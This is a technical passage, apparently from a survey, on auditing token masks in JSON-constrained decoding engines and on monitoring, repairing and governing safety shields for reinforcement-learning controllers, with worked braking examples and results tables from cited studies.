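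The exact counts may be unreliable. A violation here means that the critic estimated a high risk, not that a crash was observed. The shield uses the same critic to decide when to intervene, so an error in the critic affects both the counts and the interventions. The search also edits states directly and may create some that the real system can never reach. Replaying each reported case from a normal starting point would show which are real.

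Le and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that their method misses a violation. The proof assumes that, for every unsafe run, the graph either contains the run or marks its starting point as risky, which is much of what the audit is supposed to find out. The method is therefore more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out.

The best search also depends on the task. For insulin dosing, a simpler search that ignored how well the records covered each state reported the most violations (100). However, these were much closer to the recorded data than the violations reported by the new method.

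### An audit of token masks

Masks for language models are easier to check than most, because the requirement often exists as a separate document, such as a JSON Schema. The schema states what data written in JSON, a text format for exchanging data, may contain. For example, it may require the field "age" to hold a whole number. Software called a mask engine turns the schema into token masks. Errors in these engines can affect many users. The Guidance project reports that OpenAI had switched to its engine, llguidance, by May 2025, and that the browser Chromium and several programs for running language models also use it.

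The maintainers of JSON Schema publish a test suite for validators, which are programs that check finished JSON. Each test case contains a schema and several examples marked as valid or invalid. Geng and colleagues used this suite to test four mask engines. They split each example into tokens, fed these to the engine one at a time, and recorded whether the mask allowed every token and then allowed the text to end. An engine passed a test case only if it allowed all the valid examples and blocked all the invalid ones. They did not use a language model to generate the text, because a missing constraint could go unnoticed if the model produced valid JSON without it.

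The suite groups its cases by feature of the schema language. Geng and colleagues used 43 of the 45 categories, and the table counts those in which each problem occurred at least once:

| Problem | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine could not process a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Valid example blocked | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Invalid example allowed | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

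Guidance passed every case in 13 categories, Llamacpp and XGrammar in one each, and Outlines in none. XGrammar accepted almost every schema but often failed to enforce it. Outlines rarely allowed invalid text, partly because it rejected so many schemas that it had fewer chances to do so. Rejecting a schema is inconvenient but visible to the developer, whereas a false permit gives no warning. These figures are not error rates, because a single failure marks a whole category as failed and the suite deliberately includes unusual cases.

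Geng and colleagues also tested the engines in the more common way, by having a small language model write one output per schema. For simple function calls, 93% of the outputs were valid with XGrammar, counting only schemas it accepted, and 90% were valid with no mask. The model mostly followed these schemas even without a mask, which hid the false permits. On harder schemas, the figures were 41% and 13%. Output tests are even worse at finding false blocks, because a blocked token never appears in the output.

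### Later results for token masks

Audits from 2026 still find both kinds of error. Arjmandi tested three engines on 315 schemas, including the paper's own engine, GRID:

| Problem | GRID | llguidance | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rejected the schema | 79 | 62 | 0 |
| Valid example blocked | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Invalid example allowed | 68 | 0 | 37 |

Arjmandi attributes GRID's 68 false permits to value limits that the engine deliberately ignores. GRID had no false blocks, which is encouraging, but this result covers only the 236 schemas it accepted. If these are treated as a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of schemas for which a comparable test would find a false block is about 1.3%.

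In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard compared whole masks instead of single examples, at 431,966 positions in texts from 5,047 schemas. Building a perfect reference for checking every token is as hard as building an engine, so the test examined only tokens on which three engines disagreed. An engine that allowed the disputed token continued the text to the end, and a validator checked the result. If the text was valid, the engines that had blocked the token were wrong. If it was invalid, the engine that wrote it had wrongly allowed either that token or a later one.

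| Engine | Schemas rejected | Tokens wrongly blocked | Tokens wrongly allowed | Disagreements excluded as intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 | 3,364,811 |
| llguidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 | 3,549,667 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 | 5,064,714 |

Picard's company, which makes dotjson, decided which disagreements were intentional. Some exclusions are sensible, such as refusing strange email addresses that the standard permits, but dotjson's zero counts depend on treating more than three million exclusions as intentional. The method also misses any error that all three engines share. The totals are large partly because one position can involve thousands of tokens, most of which a model would never choose.

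Picard also measured how accurately models chose software tools and filled in their arguments. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 78.2% without a mask, 75.3% with llguidance, 75.8% with XGrammar and 80.2% with dotjson. These scores are consistent with false blocks making a model less accurate, but the test did not separate their effect from other differences between the engines.

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, looked for false permits in 305 schemas that their system had rejected because of two features it could not fully handle. XGrammar accepted 298 of them. For 124 of those, a limited search found a complete text that XGrammar allows but the schema forbids. One validator confirmed all 124 violations and a second confirmed 104. Because the search was limited, the true number may be higher. These schemas were unusually difficult, so the result doesn't give XGrammar's overall error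 rate.

One of their examples is a schema in which a value must match exactly one of five types: integer, string, number, boolean or null. XGrammar allows 0, which is a false permit because 0 is both an integer and a number. The schema therefore forbids every whole number, which its writer surely didn't intend, and a mask that enforced the schema perfectly would have enforced that mistake too.

Validators can be wrong too. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (2026) describes a tool that decides whether every text valid under one schema is also valid under another, and produces a counterexample if not. In its experiments, a generally reliable validator gave wrong verdicts on a few recurring kinds of counterexample, and a manual check and a second validator corrected them. If an engine could export its rules as a schema, running such a tool in both directions could prove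 that the mask's schema and the engine's accept the same texts, instead of relying on samples.

A text can also satisfy a correct schema and still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples in which the model chose the wrong option from a list of permitted values.

If an invalid output does no harm, unlike a robot action that causes a collision, checking it afterwards may work better than a mask. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) reports that returning a validator's error messages to the model handled 95% of 9,558 real schemas, while some popular mask engines handled as few as 50%. The extra checking typically took one to three seconds per schema.

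### Step 5: have people review the decisions

Reviewers can find errors in the requirement, such as the schema that forbids whole numbers, but they can't read a large shield directly. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed a shield for a simulated three-lane highway, with a table of 232,216 entries. They explain such shields with decision trees, which readers follow to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

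The first tree sorts situations into four groups: safe, where every action is allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action exceeds the risk limit; and unsafe, where the harm has already happened. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in situations like the current one. If a reviewer asks why the shield blocks a particular action, a third tree shows the most likely ways the action leads to harm, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

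In one example, an agent on a frozen lake is not allowed to move north. The third tree lists sequences of slips that end in a hole. Their total probability is 8%, which exceeds the limit of 7.5%. A reviewer can check each sequence and may also conclude that the limit is too strict.

For the highway, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second about 45 on average, compared with 555 for one tree that explains everything. The savings vary, and with fixed speeds a single tree for the three-lane highway has only 18 nodes, compared with 17 for the first tree alone. The smallest trees often rely on questions that a person suggested, such as how far away the nearest hole is.

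The first two trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, so reviewers see the real rules. But the trees come from the same model as the shield. If that model ignores rain, the trees will too, and their rules will be wrong on a wet road even if they are clear and consistent. Reviewers should therefore look for conditions that the trees never check. For example, an experienced driver may notice that the braking rule depends on speed and distance but not on the state of the road.

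Rieder and colleagues evaluated the trees by their size and left a user study to future work, so it is unclear how many errors people would find using the trees. An auditor can estimate this by planting errors in the mask. If reviewers miss 8 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing real ones too. It also helps to ask reviewers what they would allow before showing them what the mask allows, since a tidy explanation can make a bad decision look reasonable.

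Reviewers have time to check only a few cases. The most useful are probably the situations the trained policy meets most often, the actions it repeatedly proposes and the mask blocks, and every state in which the fallback takes over.

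## Monitoring and repairing a mask in operation

An audit tests a mask only under the conditions at the time. If the brakes later wear, the floor gets wet or someone fits a heavier load, a mask that passed every check may start to permit unsafe actions. Operators need to notice this in time and correct the mask without adding new errors.

### Checking the action and checking the world

One way a running system can check its mask is to compare the chosen action with the rules. If the rules require a car to brake near an obstacle, this check confirms that the car sent a brake command. It catches bugs in the policy or in the code that applies the mask, but it can't find errors in the rules because it relies on them.

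The other check, the model monitor, compares what happened with the assumptions behind the rules. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and the model assumes it brakes at 6 m/s². After half a second of braking, it should be moving at 9 m/s. If the speed sensor shows 11 m/s, the model or the sensor is wrong, even though the car followed the rules.

A program can check a command before it takes effect and replace it if it is bad, but checking the outcome has to wait until the command has been carried out. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can often stop and raise an error when it detects a violation. A car can't go back and try something else, so a monitor that only checks for collisions is useless. The monitor has to check a stricter condition, such as whether the car still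 has room to stop.

### Deriving both checks from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that derives both checks from a safety proof. An engineer first models the system as a loop in which the controller picks an action and the physics then runs until the next decision. The engineer then proves that every run of the loop from an acceptable starting state stays safe, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both software and continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that KeYmaera X has helped verify robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

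Take a vehicle with speed v and distance d to an obstacle. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. The model lets it accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the distance needed to stop from the higher speed reached by then. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for a train that must stop before a given point. With v = 12, A = 2, B = 6 and T = 0.5, the vehicle needs 20.3 metres. This inequality checks the action, and the literature calls such a check a controller monitor.

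The model monitor comes from a different statement, that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. ModelPlex simplifies this statement in advance into arithmetic on the values measured before and after. For the vehicle under acceleration a, the formula requires some time t between 0 and T for which

new speed = v + at, and new distance = d − vt − at²/2.

While the vehicle runs, a program evaluates the formula using the measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime. If the formula holds and the proof covered the old state, the proof also covers the new one. If the formula fails, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though a crash may still be far off.

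Real sensor readings would violate such exact equations almost immediately. The model in Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 extension therefore includes limits on sensor error and on disturbances such as wheel slip, so both the proof and the monitor allow for them. If a programmer loosens only the monitor to stop false alarms, it lets through transitions that no proof covers.

The program that runs the monitor can also contain bugs. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs still depend on the physical environment fitting the model, which the monitors check during operation.

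### Keeping several models at once

When a monitor refutes the only model, the system has no valid rules left. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It drops every model whose monitor rejects the last transition.
2. It lists the actions that are safe under all remaining models.
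3. The learning agent picks an action from the list, and the program records the result.

Suppose the designer knows only that the car brakes at either 6 or 3 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration B takes a distance of v²/(2B), so at 12 m/s the car needs 12 or 24 metres, ignoring the distance covered before the next decision. The filter requires 24 metres while both rates remain possible. The car then brakes from 12 m/s for half a second. If its speed is then 9 m/s, the filter rules out 3 m/s² and from then on requires only 12 metres at 12 m/s. If its speed is 10.5 m/s, the filter rules out 6 m/s² and still requires 24 metres.

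Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe, even while learning, if one of the candidate models is accurate. The accurate model's monitor accepts every real transition, so the algorithm never drops that model. Every action the algorithm allows is therefore safe under an accurate model.

If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 36 metres to stop from 12 m/s. Both candidate models are then wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the car starts braking 24 metres from a wall, it hits the wall at about 6.9 m/s. Its speed after half a second is 11 m/s, which refutes both models, but by then it can no longer stop in time. A brake test on an open road would have given the same reading before the car was near a wall.

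The published algorithm doesn't handle the case where every candidate model has been ruled out. Step 2 allows actions that are safe under all remaining models, and when no models remain, every action meets that condition. A program that followed the listing literally would remove every restriction just after its models were all found to be wrong. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming an accurate candidate, but a real program needs to detect that no models are left and switch to a fallback.

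Sensor error can also hide the problem. If the measured change in speed may be off by 0.6 m/s, a reading of 11 m/s is compatible with the weaker model's prediction of 10.5 m/s. After a full second of braking, the model predicts 9 m/s and the car is moving at 10 m/s, a difference too large for sensor error to explain.

Driving at a steady speed reveals nothing about the brakes, so Fulton and Platzer describe a second version of the algorithm that favours informative actions among those that are safe under every candidate model. They prove that it eventually eliminates all the wrong models if, in every state, some safe action would expose each of them. This is a strong condition that fails, for example, when the car is parked.

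Their main experiment simulated cruise control with an unknown factor that scaled the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204. The candidate models included the true one by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the true model is missing.

In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The program restored all the candidate models between the two tasks, since a model refuted in one may be right in the next. Brake models also need to be restored, which the basic algorithm never does once it has dropped them. Results from a dry road may refute the model with weaker braking, but that model may be accurate an hour later in the rain.

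### Tightening bounds during operation

A short list of candidates is a crude way to describe a quantity that can take any value. The shields of Feng and colleagues use bounds instead, and narrow them as measurements arrive:

1. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities. For example, a train's actual acceleration may be θ times the commanded one, plus φ.
2. The expert proves, before operation, that the shield is safe for any correct bounds on θ and φ, and that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.
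3. The running system measures the acceleration and computes new bounds. Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the program subtracts from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are.
4. The shield checks each action against the current bounds and replaces it if necessary.

Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the probability that an update is wrong must be at most one in a million. A single measurement needs a margin of 0.95 m/s², while the average of 16 needs 0.24 m/s². Waiting for more measurements uses the budget better but keeps the shield strict for longer. A learned policy decides how long to wait. It is told which measurements exist but not their values, and it can't reuse a measurement at a later step. These restrictions prevent it from measuring the brakes 16 times and keeping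 only the most favourable result.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, one of them with two settings. In the river task, a robot must find a bridge in the dark. In the aircraft task, the agent must avoid another plane that may not be cooperating.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a known hill circuit | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
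| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smoother tracks and noisier sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either shield never crashed. The adaptive shield recovered much of the return lost with fixed bounds. It also made success possible in the river task, where the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The shields added at most 15% to the training time.

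Most tasks allowed a failure probability of one in ten million per episode. This guarantees that the chance of at least one failure is no more than 0.1% over 10,000 episodes, but the bound rises to 10% over a million. An operator with a large fleet therefore needs a much lower limit per episode.

The guarantee also requires the environment to match the rest of the model, including the assumed sensor noise. The unknown quantities in the train example must stay constant, because the program replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If the brakes weaken after the shield has set a bound based on strong braking, the shield keeps that bound. Resetting the bounds before each trip ensures that an outdated bound lasts no longer than the current trip, and a separate model monitor could detect the change during the trip.

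### Repairing a false assumption

Sometimes the error is in the model's logic, and adjusting its numbers will not fix it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after a sensor detects methane, which could explode. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

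Their system repairs the rules in five steps:

1. A checker compares each observation with the assumptions.
2. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent.
3. A learning program weakens the assumptions enough to admit what happened. In the mine, it drops the claim that high water and methane never coincide.
4. A second program checks whether any controller can still meet every demand. If one can, the program builds a new shield.
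5. If none can, the program produces an example of how the environment could force a failure. The learning program then weakens the demands until some controller can meet them.

In the mine, the repair changes the rule to pump after high water so that it applies only when there is no methane. Logically, the repair could just as well have kept the pumping rule and relaxed the methane rule. Georgescu and colleagues gave the methane rule priority because an explosion is so dangerous. A designer should rank the rules in advance, since a repair program can't determine from the logic alone which matters most.

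They trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and then tested them where it sometimes failed. The table shows averages over ten training runs:

| Shield | Runs obeying the rules, training | Runs obeying the rules, test | Test reward | Share of test actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −672 | not applicable |
| Enforces only one demand | 0% | 0% | −669 | 1% |
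| Enforces both, steps aside when they conflict | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Repairs its rules | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The repair reduced reward only slightly. A score of 100% means that the repaired rules were always followed, but water can still rise in the mine because the pump stays off while methane is present.

The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that rescues divers. The shield relied on the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once the level reached 48. The submarine always ran out of oxygen with the original shield and never did with the repaired one. The program logs each step of a repair in a form an operator can read. In one example, it removes the false assumption, finds that no controller can meet every requirement, and drops the requirements that the submarine keep rescuing divers in two of the depth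 zones.

This kind of repair accounts for the violation that occurred but may not prevent the next one. For example, a shield updated to account for a loss of one or two units of oxygen still doesn't account for a loss of three. The method also assumes that the agent can pause, which is possible in a game but not in an aircraft in flight.

Some assumptions can't be refuted, such as the mine designers' assumption that the methane will eventually clear for long enough to pump out the water. However long the methane has lasted, it could still clear tomorrow, so the checker can only warn that it has lasted unusually long. If the designers instead assume that the methane will clear within six hours, the assumption is refuted once the methane has lasted six hours.

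### What to log

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of safety in robots, recommend logging the software version, the hardware configuration, the observations, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. For a mask, four kinds of event deserve their own records:

| Event | What may have caused it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Override | a bad proposal, a false block or changed conditions | both actions and the rule that blocked the proposal |
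| Empty mask | conflicting rules, or a state with no safe action | each component mask, and what the fallback did |
| Refuted transition | a wrong model or a faulty sensor | the raw readings before and after |
| Disagreement between two masks | an error in at least one of them | both outputs and what happened next |

The second mask in the last row can be a proposed new version or one computed from a separate model. It runs alongside the first without controlling anything.

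A rising override rate can be an early warning. Yang and colleagues note that frequent interventions by a safety filter may indicate shrinking margins, even if no single intervention counts as a failure. But the rate alone doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a warehouse robot's filter overrides 1% of actions in open areas and 11% in narrow aisles. If the robot's time in the aisles grows from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 6%, although neither the filter nor the policy has changed. The log should therefore break down the rate by situation, policy version and rule.

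A low override rate doesn't prove safety either. In the mine, the shield that overrode only 1% of actions allowed rule violations in every run. False permits don't cause overrides, and a policy trained under a filter may have learned to avoid the actions it blocks, including harmless ones. A mask that removes actions before the policy chooses produces no overrides to count.

Each alarm also needs a response, a deadline and someone responsible for it. A car at 12 m/s covers 6 metres in half a second, so an alarm about its brakes has to trigger an automatic response. An engineer can investigate a slow rise in the override rate later.

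### Testing blocked actions on purpose

Model monitors detect false permits more easily than false blocks, because they check only actions that the system has taken. An allowed action can sometimes reveal a false block. In the car example, the filter blocks driving closer than 24 metres, but the car can test its brakes at any distance, and a good result removes the block. The active version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm relies on such allowed actions to correct false blocks, because it never tries an action that any remaining candidate model classifies as unsafe. If only the blocked action would reveal the error, the algorithm keeps the false block indefinitely.

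Someone then has to test the blocked action, first in a simulator that has its own description of the environment. Tests on the real machine can follow, at low speed or with a safety net, and with a supervisor who can stop them. The acceptable risk should determine the number of trials, as in the wet ledge example.

### Who may change a mask

A mask is a hard filter only if the agent cannot edit it. Yang and colleagues recommend separating the model that proposes actions from the system that authorises them, and giving each component only the permissions it needs. So neither the policy nor its training program should be able to write to the mask.

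Permissions can also depend on the type of change. An operator who sees a new hazard should be able to add a restriction as soon as they have checked that it leaves the system at least one safe action. Removing a restriction can usually wait for a second person to review the evidence. In automatic repair, a program can reasonably revise an assumption on its own, for example to allow for oxygen falling faster than expected, but a person should approve dropping any safety demand, either at the time or through a ranking agreed beforehand.

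Any change to the mask also requires rechecking the policy. Suppose a mask has always blocked the third of three actions in some state. The policy gives the first two a logit of 1 each, and the third happens to have a logit of 4, which training in that state never corrected. If someone removes the block, the policy will take the third action 91% of the time, although it has never tried it there. A new restriction can also cause errors by pushing the policy into states that it rarely visited in training.

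Changing the shield during the Seaquest test may have lowered agents' scores. Agents trained with the repaired shield from the start averaged 75.6 in the test, compared with 58.8 for agents whose shield changed during it. Each average comes from five training runs with widely varying scores, so the difference could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest running targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system for changes to its core behaviour or physical authority. The old mask should remain available in case the new one performs worse, unless the old one has turned out to be unsafe.

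### When the fallback makes the same mistake

A fallback may depend on the same false assumption as the filter. In the car example, the filter lets the car approach to within 24 metres because it assumes braking of at least 3 m/s². The obvious fallback is to brake as hard as possible, but if the car can only brake at 2 m/s², it won't stop in time.

The formal guarantees don't remove this problem. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command or a detected model violation, but both theorems assume that the system follows the modelled physics while the fallback acts. Feng and colleagues compute the fallback from the same model and bounds as the shield. Their proofs show that the fallback works if the model is right, but an operator most needs the fallback when the model has been refuted.

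The usual remedy is to give the fallback or the monitor its own sensors, model or brakes. How much this helps depends on how independent these parts are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that learned components which share data or internal representations can fail together. Yang and colleagues add that duplicate parts may share software, calibration or a power supply. Duplicate sensors can fail together too, as they did on the Airbus over Spain.

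Even a small overlap between the errors of a filter and its backup check can make it much more likely that both miss a hazard. Suppose each misses 1% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01% of hazards. If a tenth of each one's misses come from a shared cause that disables both, they both miss about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as many.

If either of two independent checks can stop the robot, their false blocks add up, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when the checks disagree.

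A more cautious fallback helps only if the filter leaves it enough room. A fallback that assumes braking of just 2 m/s² can't stop a car travelling at 12 m/s when it is 24 metres from a wall. At that distance, the car would have had to be going no faster than 9.8 m/s. The filter must therefore reserve the extra distance even while its own model appears correct, which slows the car on every trip.
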